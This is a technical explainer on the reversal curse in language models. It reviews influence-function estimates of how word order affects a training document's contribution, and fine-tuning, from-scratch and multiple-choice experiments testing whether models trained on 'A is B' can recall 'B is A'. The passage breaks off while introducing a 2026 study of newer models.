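# Word order, training-data influence and the reversal curse in language models

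## What do "influence" and "reversal curse" mean?

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in language models. A model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" can usually supply B when a prompt mentions A, but often cannot supply A when a prompt mentions B. Two research groups reported this asymmetry. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training documents contribute to a model's outputs, and found that a document's contribution shrank sharply when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*, where they trained models on invented facts in one order and questioned them in both.

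### Next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Models that work from left to right in this way are called autoregressive, and they are the most common kind in use.

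A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them to make the tokens in the training text more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set.

Take the sentence "Paris is France's capital", and treat each word as one token. The probability of the whole sentence is a product of four conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given":

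$$P(\text{Paris}) \times P(\text{is} \mid \text{Paris}) \times P(\text{France's} \mid \text{Paris is}) \times P(\text{capital} \mid \text{Paris is France's})$$

If a model gave these the values 0.001, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, the sentence would have a probability of one in a million. Such products shrink quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this sentence is about −13.8. The training loss on the sentence is the same number without its minus sign, and training reduces this loss.

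The same fact can be written in the opposite order, as "France's capital is Paris". The probability of this sentence is also a product of four factors, the last of which is $P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{France's capital is})$. The two products have no factor in common, so training on one sentence rewards none of the predictions needed for the other. It could still improve those predictions, because the same parameters produce all of them, but finding out whether it does takes an experiment.

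Some models instead learn by masked prediction, where training hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the visible ones, including those that come later. Such a model can practice predicting "Paris" from "France's capital" even when "Paris" comes first in the sentence.

### Queries and influence

To measure what a document contributes, one first has to say to what. Grosse and colleagues use a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. In one of theirs the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington". They score only the completion:

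$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The words of the prompt set the conditions and earn nothing themselves. One side effect matters later: a document can raise the score simply by making the name "George Washington" more probable everywhere, without teaching the model anything about presidents.

A document's influence is how much the log-probability of a completion would change if someone added one more copy of the document to the training set. One can measure this directly by training on the document and comparing the model before and after, which gives the empirical influence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that retraining a large model for every document of interest would take too much computation to be practical.

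An influence function is a formula that estimates the answer from the trained model alone. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to neural networks. The trick is to make "adding a document" a matter of degree. Give the document $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, and ask how the best parameters $\theta^*$ start to move as $\epsilon$ rises from zero. Calculus supplies the rate of movement, and a second step converts it into a change in the query's score:

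$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- **The document gradient**, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$, is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss on the document rises as that parameter increases. Training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign in front of the formula.
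- **The inverse Hessian**, $H^{-1}$, accounts for the rest of the training set. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, even a small move spoils the predictions on other documents. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the document's push in stiff directions and lets it through in slack ones.
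- **The query gradient**, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)$, gives the rate at which the completion's log-probability rises with each parameter. Combining it with the shift in parameters yields a single number.

If a model had only one parameter, with a query gradient of 3, a document gradient of −4 and a curvature of 2, the influence would be −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6, so the document would make the completion more likely. With a curvature of 20, the influence would be only 0.6. In a real model with billions of parameters, an influence near zero means either that the document mostly shifts parameters the completion does not depend on, or that the helpful and harmful shifts cancel out.

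The meaning of a positive influence differs between papers. Grosse and colleagues measure the effect on log-probability, so a positive influence means that adding the document makes the completion more likely. Koh and Liang measured the effect on the loss, so a positive influence means that adding the document makes the prediction worse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) starts from how the loss changes when a document is removed, so a positive influence again means that the document helps.

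The formula gives a rate, and multiplying it by the weight of one extra copy of a document gives the predicted change. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues report, an influence of 1 means that one added copy raises the log-probability of the entire completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no document reached 1 for the eight queries whose distributions they plotted. A great many documents seem to contribute a little each to a completion's probability.

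Influence is hard to compute for large models because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has roughly 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately, builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, and then corrects its strength along each direction. This made it feasible to estimate influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. EK-FAC is still in use, for instance in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

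The result is an estimate because the formula assumes that training has settled at a single best set of parameters, which does not happen in large networks, and it describes only small changes around the finished model. But the formula can also be applied to documents outside the training set, so a researcher can write a sentence, compute its influence on a query, then change the sentence and compute the influence again.

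### Forward and reverse

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) calls the entity that a training statement names first (A) the source, and the one it names second (B) the target. These labels stay the same whichever order a question uses. Forward order is the order of the training statement, so a forward query gives the source and asks for the target. A reverse query gives the target and asks for the source.

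Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Tereshkova is the source and the description is the target. "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" is a forward query, and "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" is a reverse query. These labels depend on the order in the training text, so if the text had put the description first, the second question would be the forward query.

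The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on a fact in forward order to recall it in reverse order. Berglund and colleagues also give a stricter version in terms of probabilities. When the model is prompted with the description $d$, the probability of the correct name, $P(n \mid d)$, is no higher than that of a random name, $P(n_r \mid d)$. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model answers wrongly, because a model could answer wrongly and still have learned to give the correct name a higher probability than a random one.

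"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues warn against taking them literally (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). The reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" needs the relation "son" instead of "mother". Some statements have no valid simple reverse. For example, "every dog is a mammal" does not imply that every mammal is a dog. A fair test uses only reverse questions whose answers follow from the training statement.

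The reversal curse persists in models released since 2023. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent left-to-right model, on facts stated in one order. On every dataset, the model answered at least 81 percent of forward queries correctly but at most 3 percent of reverse queries.

The influence work keeps the query the same and changes the order of the document, while the training experiments keep the documents the same and change the order of the query. Both compare cases where the training text and the query have the same order with cases where they don't, so their results are relevant to each other.

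### In-context and in-weights information

A model can use both in-context and in-weights information. In-context information is in the prompt. In-weights information was stored in the model's parameters during training and is not repeated in the prompt.

The reversal curse affects only information stored in a model's weights. Berglund and colleagues found that models reverse "A is B" almost without error when the statement is in the prompt, so the failure comes from retrieving the fact from the weights, not from making the inference. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about step-by-step reasoning, which can help a model use evidence that is already available but does not guarantee that the model will retrieve the evidence it needs.

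An earlier paper, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), found that small models trained on artificial data tended to apply general rules to what they had learned in training but to compare new cases directly with the examples in a prompt. Models pretrained on natural language used the prompt in a much more rule-based way, and larger models did so more. A model's success with a fact in its prompt is therefore poor evidence of how well it can use the same fact from its weights.

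### Three ways to change a statement

Suppose a training document contains the sentence about Tereshkova. One can alter it in three ways that are easy to run together.

| Change | Example | Words | Order | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording in the same order | Valentina Tereshkova became the first female ever to fly beyond the atmosphere. | Many differ | Same | Same |
| Reversing the order | The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova. | Same | Reversed | Same |
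| Changing the meaning | Valentina Tereshkova was the second woman to travel to space. | One differs | Same | Different |

Which of these changes a model's learning is sensitive to depends on what training stores. If training stored only exact strings of words, all three would matter. If it stored only which words tend to occur together, reversing the order or replacing "first" with "second" would make almost no difference. If it stored the fact itself, in a form the model could use to answer any question about it, rewording and reversal would have no effect, but the change of meaning would.

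Real documents freely mix changes in wording, order and meaning, so both groups had to design text that separated them. Berglund and colleagues gave their models many paraphrases of each invented fact, but every paraphrase kept the name and the description in their original order. The varied wording could then help the models without showing them the reverse order. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about Zorald Pfaff, first president of the imaginary Republic of Astrobia, and varied the wording, order and meaning separately. Because the country does not exist, the models could not have learned the answer in pretraining.

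## What happens to a document's influence when its word order is flipped?

Grosse and colleagues came across the order effect while trying to find out which training documents did most to make a model produce a given completion. For each query, they estimated the influence of a large sample of training text. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said they needed a sample of about 10 million sequences.

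One query was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counts toward the score. The most influential documents consistently contained a phrase about the first president somewhere before the name George Washington. For the smallest model, one of these documents was a passage on James Buchanan's poor standing among historians that continued into a list of presidents. Another was a scraped web page, partly about personal finance in Malaysia, with a line on what American schools teach about the first president. The top documents for larger models varied considerably in phrasing, but the phrase about the first president still came before the name.

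In the talk, Grosse raises the possibility that this pattern only reflects how often each order occurs in English. If writers usually mention the office before the name, most of the top documents will have that order, even if the model learns equally well from both. A search through existing text can't rule this out, because the researcher doesn't control how often each order occurs. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote their own sentences and estimated what each would contribute if added to the training set.

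### Two invented facts

Grosse and colleagues built the test around two queries. One pairs the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other pairs "Gleem is composed of" with "hydrogenium and oxium". Astrobia and Gleem are made up, but they report similar patterns for versions with real facts.

Influence scores are only comparable within a query. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential document for the largest model quoted the line word for word but scored only 0.009. For a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the top document scored 0.452. A low score therefore means little without other documents' scores on the same query. The invented sentences, which fall into six groups, provide that comparison.

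Grosse and colleagues started with a document that repeats the query exactly, then expressed the same fact in other words, keeping the office before the name. The document's influence hardly changed, which would not happen if the model had only memorized one string of words.

Deleting the completion, "Zorald Pfaff", and leaving the rest of the document reduced its influence to nearly zero. Sharing words with the prompt gives a document almost no influence by itself. Deleting "hydrogenium and oxium" from the gleem sentences had the same effect.

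Changing the sentence to express a different fact, such as Pfaff holding another office or governing another country, reduced its influence. This shows that the influence estimate depends on more than whether the right name appears in the right place.

**Irrelevant text.** Sentences about unrelated matters had an influence near zero, which gives a floor for the other scores.

The flipped sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", states the same fact as the sentences in matching order, in almost the same words. Its influence was much lower than theirs but still above the floor. On its own, this result would suggest that a model learns a lot from one order and a little from the other.

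When the researchers cut the part about Astrobia from the flipped sentence and left the name, the sentence's influence stayed the same. Removing the word "gleem" from the flipped sentences also had essentially no effect on their influence.

### What the bare name accounts for

The last comparison matters most to the argument because it shows that the flipped sentence's remaining influence comes entirely from the name, not from the information that Pfaff was president of anything.

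One can make this precise. Write "office" for the words about the presidency of Astrobia. Because the training loss adds up over tokens, the loss on the flipped sentence splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{name, office}) = \mathcal{L}(\text{name}) + \mathcal{L}(\text{office} \mid \text{name})$$

The influence formula multiplies the document's gradient by quantities that don't depend on the document. If the loss is a sum, the influence is therefore a sum as well:

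$$\mathcal{I}(\text{name, office}) = \mathcal{I}(\text{name}) + \mathcal{I}(\text{office} \mid \text{name})$$

Grosse and colleagues found that the whole flipped sentence and the bare name had about the same influence, so the remaining term must be close to zero. This means that training the model to predict the office from the name does not measurably help it predict the name from the office. As long as the flipped sentence begins with the name, this follows from the arithmetic of the estimate, without further assumptions about how the model works.

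The loss on the sentence in matching order also splits into the loss on the office and the loss on the name given the office. Deleting the name leaves only the loss on the office, which Grosse and colleagues found had almost no influence. So nearly all of the high score comes from training on the same prediction that is measured in the query.

| What the model practices predicting | Order of the document | Influence on the query |
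|---|---|---|
| The office, with nothing before it | Matching | Near zero |
| The name, after the office | Matching | High |
| The name, with nothing before it | Flipped | Low, but above zero |
| The office, after the name | Flipped | Near zero |

A document containing only the name "Zorald Pfaff" still has influence. The name is several tokens long, so the document trains the model to finish the name once it has begun, and also makes the name a little more likely everywhere.

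When the key phrases change places, the relation's contribution to influence falls to near zero, but the flipped sentence's total score stays above that of irrelevant text. The statement in Grosse and colleagues' abstract that influence decays to near zero therefore applies only to the relation's contribution.

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) misreads the same work in the opposite direction, citing it as showing that exposure to "A belongs to B" makes a model more likely to produce both that statement and "B belongs to A". A positive score for a flipped sentence no longer supports this reading once the names' own contribution is subtracted.

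Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a network divides processing between its lower and upper layers. They also warn that training could still transfer knowledge from one word order to the other in ways their local estimates do not capture.

### Translation from English to Mandarin

An effect found with two made-up facts might be specific to made-up facts. The translation test is useful because it starts from documents that were in the training data and concerns a skill instead of a single association.

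The prompt for this query is a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential documents had English text followed by a Mandarin translation, and few had the reverse order. Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these documents and estimated their influence again. They report that the influence fell by at least an order of magnitude, in some cases to a level that could be random noise. These scores come from the 52-billion-parameter model, and other model sizes showed the same trend.

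The documents need not be about dogs or frisbees. Grosse and colleagues show one about a singer's career, in which a rough Mandarin translation follows each English sentence. It can contribute to the query by giving the model practice at producing Mandarin from English, and most of that contribution disappears when the Mandarin comes first.

| Version of the displayed document | Influence | Effect of one added copy on the completion's probability |
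|---|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 | Up about 12 percent |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 | Up about 3 percent |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 | Up about 2 percent |

In the displayed pair, influence drops from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of about four. This is well short of the tenfold reduction that Grosse and colleagues describe for the set, so citing the pair as an example of "an order of magnitude" overstates the drop.

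The Mandarin-only version is the baseline here, as the bare name was for Astrobia. Subtracting its score of 0.020 from the other two shows that the English text adds 0.096 in matching order and 0.010 in flipped order, a nearly tenfold difference. This subtraction is rougher than the one for Pfaff. Deleting the English sentences changes the context in which the model predicts all the later Mandarin ones, so the parts no longer add up exactly.

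The flipped document is also an imperfect control. It alternates between the languages, so most of its Mandarin sentences still come directly after an English sentence, though not the one they translate. The model could therefore still learn from it that Mandarin tends to follow English. The leftover 0.010 may come partly from this, or it may be noise.

### Limits of the design

Grosse says in the talk that the group based its finding about the Astrobia and gleem sentences on influence estimates alone and did not check it by training a model on them. The finding is therefore a prediction about what training would do, and its reliability depends on how accurate the influence formula is.

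Two invented facts, one translation task and the original observation about George Washington are enough to show that these models had the asymmetry, but too few to show much about how its size varies between kinds of relation. Both invented facts are short statements whose answer is a name or a pair of names, and the results might differ for a longer explanation that spreads the same information over several sentences.

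Anthropic ran the wider study in 2023 on four of its own pretrained models, which outside researchers cannot download to repeat the test. The models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and none had gone through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The effect persisted at all four sizes, even though the larger models showed more abstract patterns of influence on other queries. The study did not test models with more than 52 billion parameters.

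A more technical restriction bears directly on word order. Transformers, the networks behind these models, have two main types of layer. Attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's position separately. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues estimated influence only through the MLP weights and treated the attention weights as fixed. They chose the MLP weights because these make up most of the network and earlier research had traced factual knowledge to them. They accept that the estimate probably misses some influence that passes through other weights.

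The method omits attention weights for both word orders, so the omission does not explain why sentences in matching order score so much higher on the measured weights. But if a flipped sentence taught the model its relation mainly through attention weights, the method would miss it.

### Later tests on open models

No one appears to have published a replication of the order test that uses influence functions on open models. The method is probably not the obstacle, since researchers outside Anthropic also use EK-FAC. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, built on it to trace the predictions of fine-tuned models back to their pretraining data. Fitting the curvature takes the most computation, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a few dozen handwritten sentences after that takes little.

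Matelsky and colleagues came closest to a replication by measuring empirical influence in Phi-3, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. They put invented words such as "klarbu" and "pimjon" into short statements of fact. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each statement alone and recorded how the loss changed on each of the others. They repeated this with ten sets of invented words and averaged the results.

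In one test, Matelsky and colleagues used the statement "A belongs to the set of B" and two statements that put B first. "B is a set that contains A" follows from the original, but "B belongs to the set of A" does not, and for ordinary sets and members it would be false. Including both is useful because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, simply exchanging A and B can end up measuring whether a model reverses facts when it shouldn't. A model that had learned the fact should predict the valid statement better after training, but not the invalid one. Phi-3 did not distinguish them. It did better when the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, though token order still mattered more than Matelsky and colleagues thought reasonable.

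These results fit the Astrobia experiment. Both B-first statements contain the same two invented words, so a model that had mainly learned to spell those words would predict both statements more easily. But the experiment can't confirm this, because Matelsky and colleagues score the whole statement, averaged over its tokens, which combines the invented words, the phrase "belongs to the set of" and the link between them into one number. Grosse and colleagues scored only the completion and then measured the bare name separately, so they could separate the name's contribution from the relation's. Matelsky and colleagues also trained on one statement at a time with a very low learning rate, so the model had little chance to learn any fact well in either direction.

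Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied a related question about format in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. The resulting 35 datasets let them change the task or the format while holding the other constant. They then compared the gradients that the datasets produced in open models from the OLMo, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The more two gradients point in the same direction, the more training on one dataset should help with the other.

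Different tasks in the same class of format had a similarity of about 0.4, on a scale where a dataset compared with itself scores 1. The same task in different classes of format had a similarity of about zero. This pattern held from early pretraining checkpoints to fully trained models.

Kim and colleagues did not test word order, and their measure is simpler than an influence function because it omits the inverse Hessian. They studied fine-tuning examples, and they note that the influence of pretraining documents is a different matter. Part of their result could be expected from the Astrobia sentences. Changing the answer format changes the tokens that the model has to predict, and in the Astrobia case, too, a document without the right completion had almost no influence.

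Both studies suggest that content can matter when the form is the same. A similarity of 0.4 is well below 1, so the task may still matter among datasets with the same format. Among the Astrobia sentences, changing the meaning lowered the influence when the word order matched, but when the order was flipped, even removing the relation made no difference.

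## If a model is trained on "A is B", can it answer questions that need "B is A"?

If the influence estimates are right, training a model on a fact in one order should barely help it recall the fact in the other. Berglund and colleagues tested this directly in 2023 by training models on facts that couldn't have been in their earlier training data, then asking about them in both orders. The models almost never answered the reverse questions correctly.

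### Thirty invented people

GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the researchers paired them at random. They sorted the pairs into three groups of 30. The name always came before the description in the name-first group and after it in the description-first group. The third group stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that facts can come either way round. The researchers did not test the models on this group.

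Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, so each of the two one-order groups had 900 training documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on all three groups together, then tested them on ten new prompts per fact. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Order of the training facts | Forward queries correct | Reverse queries correct |
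|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0 percent is partly due to the scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

The reverse scores are lower than the 3.3 percent expected from guessing at random among the 30 names in the right group. This is probably because the model was trained to produce names after descriptions, but only names from the other two groups. If it gave one of those names whenever a prompt contained a description, it would get every name-first fact wrong.

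### Accuracy and probability

That explanation points to a weakness in the accuracy test, which records only the model's top answer. Suppose training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand. The log-probability would rise by 6.9, a clear sign that the model had learned something in the reverse direction. But the model would still rank another name first, so its accuracy would still be zero.

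To look for gains of this kind, Berglund and colleagues prompted their models with the descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning makes all the invented names more probable whatever the prompt, and comparing two of them removes this general increase, much as the bare name did for the sentences about Astrobia.

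The researchers trained three copies of GPT-3 at each of four sizes, for 12 runs in total. In every run but one, both averages lay between −9 and −12. The correct name was slightly *less* probable than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, and the average difference across all 12 was about 0.5. Two statistical tests found no significant difference in any run.

With only 30 facts per run, these tests could miss a small gain, though the averages go in the opposite direction. More importantly, the researchers ran this comparison only on name-first facts, so the only evidence from GPT-3 on description-first facts is the accuracy score.

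### Changes that made no difference

To check whether a better setup would teach the models to answer in reverse, the researchers included the both-order group and the paraphrases. They also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, and 12 combinations on Llama-1, with 7 billion. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.

They then enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact, or 40,000 documents. After training on it, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 99.9 percent of forward queries about description-first facts and none of the reverse ones. On name-first facts, it answered only 9.8 percent of forward queries, perhaps because the greater variety of phrasing made exact matches rarer. It also answered none of the reverse queries about those facts, but this is weaker evidence of a reversal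 failure because there was no sign that it could recall most of them in either order.

Another variation used prompt tuning, which trains a short string of artificial input tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers applied it to Llama-1 with 30 versions of the single fact about Daphne Barrington. Afterward the model predicted her name no better from her own description than from unrelated ones. In a further experiment, models that learned instructions instead of facts showed a similar asymmetry.

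Later work with newer models found the same result. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) randomly paired real names as husband and wife or parent and child, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 pairs at a time. When the training data stated the relation only in the forward order, accuracy on reverse questions stayed at zero.

### The same statement in the prompt

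The models might have failed because they did not understand the questions or could not reverse a statement. To check this, Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it each statement in the prompt and asked it to restate it in the other order. They tested four model sizes on both kinds of fact. Seven of the eight scores were 100 percent, and the smallest model had the only lower score, 96.67 percent, or one miss in 30.

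So even the smallest model can turn these statements around when it can read them. A model might still fail on relations that need a different word in reverse, such as "husband" and "wife", because it never learned which words go together. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated this problem from the effect of word order in controlled experiments on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. It concludes that most of the failure comes from the order of the training text, not from poor understanding of inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

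### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents adds only a little to what a model has already learned. A model trained on many more facts during pretraining might store them more flexibly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this within days of the first reports of the reversal curse by training models from scratch on text they fully controlled.

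Their main dataset describes 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and employer's city. The person's name always comes at the start. Asking for the name given the other details is a reverse query in the sense used here, though they call it an inverse search.

To teach the models the question format, the researchers also trained them on reverse questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models had therefore seen everyone's biography, along with questions and answers about tens of thousands of people in exactly the format of the test. This is far more help than the 30 facts shown in both orders in the GPT-3 experiment.

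The ten tasks differed in how much information they provided. The hardest provided only a date of birth, which several people might share, while the easiest provided all six details and required only the first name. There were 400 possible first names, so a random guess would be right about 0.25 percent of the time.

Accuracy was close to zero on all ten tasks, including the easiest, whether the questions came after the biographies or alongside them from the beginning. Giving each person five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled didn't help, although models trained on that data answered more than 96 percent of forward questions correctly after fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with the Llama and Mistral designs, with models about 5.5 times larger, and with up to 50 times as many people.

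Accuracy rose only when the biographies were rewritten so that some details came before the first mention of the name. One version repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so the date of birth in one sentence often came before the name in the next. This did not help, probably because the model could copy the name from earlier in the same biography instead of working it out from the date. So a document can contain both orders and still give a model little training in recalling the fact in reverse.

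Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, between June and September 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time. But reciting a novel backward is quite different from reversing a fact, and no one would expect even a reader who understood the book to do it. The invented biographies are better evidence because the researchers knew everything in the models' training data.

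### Choosing from a list

In all of these experiments, the model has to produce the answer unaided. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that included the answer among four options, and its results are the main challenge to the claim that models fail to learn "B is A".

They reused the invented celebrities, except the group described in both orders, and fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families. They asked each question in both open and multiple-choice form. The wrong options came from the same group of facts as the right one, so a model could not succeed just by recognizing a name from training. The table gives the range across the six models. Random choice among the four options would score 25 percent.

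| Training order | Question | Open | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: gives the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Reverse: gives the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Forward: gives the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Reverse: gives the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The reversal curse appears as usual on open questions. The 5 to 11 percent in the last row may reflect only common words, since the score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response. When the models are given options, the order of the question no longer matters for facts stated name first. Models that almost never produced a name from its description could pick that name out of four about 70 percent of the time.

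Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp that A and B are the same. The result refutes the strongest version of the reversal curse, that training on "A is B" gives a model nothing it can use to answer a reverse question. But it doesn't show that the model can get from the description to the name. With four names in the prompt, the model can work entirely in the forward order, starting from each name, recalling the description that goes with it, and checking which description fits the question.

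The description-first facts partly support this reading. Training on these facts never gave the model practice at going from a name to a description, so it can't get from the names in the options to the descriptions. Oddly, it doesn't use the description in the question either, although without options it gets from that description to the right name at least 85 percent of the time. When the question offers four names, one of them correct, the model does no better than chance.

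To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When the question gave a description and the training text had also put the description first, the models still began the fact with a name in 71 to 89 percent of cases. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, was the composer, and chose him. Models without the fine-tuning did the same with real celebrities, though the researchers had first checked that the models could identify every one from a description.

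Measurements inside two Llama 2 models also showed that, in the middle and later layers, the names in the prompt affected the choice of answer more than the descriptions did. Lin and colleagues call this a thinking bias, a tendency to start from a person's name when recalling facts about them. They did not establish its cause and could not remove it with further training. Scores stayed at chance even after twenty passes through the description-first data instead of three. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved answers only about the people in those questions.

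A simpler possible explanation is that a model chooses the name that occurred together with the description in training, without representing how the two relate. Lin and colleagues reply that names and descriptions occurred together just as often in the description-first facts, where the models failed. This is a good argument against the idea that models only count which words appear together, but it doesn't rule out a one-way association from name to description, which would be enough to produce the name-first scores.

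### What each test can show

These results do not contradict each other, because tests of free recall, raised probability and recognition give the model different information and measure different things.

| Test | What the prompt contains | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The description alone | The model can retrieve the name from its weights | The name may have become more probable without reaching the top |
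| Raised probability | The description alone | Training left some link from description to name, however weak | The model may still use a link from name to description if it sees the name |
| Recognition | The description and several names | Training linked the two in at least one direction | The model may be able to recall the name when there are no options |

Free recall and raised probability both test the reverse direction. A model that gives the correct name no higher probability than a random one will also fail at free recall, except by luck, so the log-probability result is more informative than the zero accuracy. Recognition isn't a more lenient version of either test, because the answer options let the model work in the forward order. It also isn't always easier, since the models passed free recall but failed recognition on description-first facts.

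The experiments on invented facts suggest that a model trained on facts in one order can use them to check a proposed answer, at least when the names came first in training. But this training does not make the model more likely to produce the right answer to a reverse question when no answer is proposed.

### Celebrities and their parents

In the best-known example of the reversal curse, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. The example comes from a less controlled experiment, on facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining. Berglund and colleagues took 1,000 popular celebrities from IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It could do so 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity for 33 percent of the pairs.

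The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 33 percent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs is 100 percent by construction. This selection exaggerates the gap, because some of the forward answers will have been lucky. But the scoring of the reverse questions was generous. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which reuses the questions, notes that one correct answer in ten tries counted as success. The original researchers allowed ten tries because a model might reasonably name a sibling. The average score over single tries was 28 percent.

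A more serious problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data. The web probably has many more sentences that name the celebrity before the parent than sentences in the opposite order. If so, the reversal curse predicts the asymmetry, because the model would need examples of each order. But the parents' names are also rare in general, and a model may do badly on any question that starts from a rare name. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

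OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the effect of that training could have extended to the parents of famous people. To check, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 base models, which had no such training. These too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Privacy training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could still have lowered GPT-4's score. The researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, and the 79 and 33 percent are best treated as an illustration from 2023.

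### Newer models on real facts

Models released since then do much better on reversed questions about the real world, but a smaller gap remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A forward question names the entity that the article mentions first and asks for the second, and a reverse question does the opposite. For example, an article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson. Asking which bassist helped form the band is therefore a forward question, and asking which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again is a reverse question.

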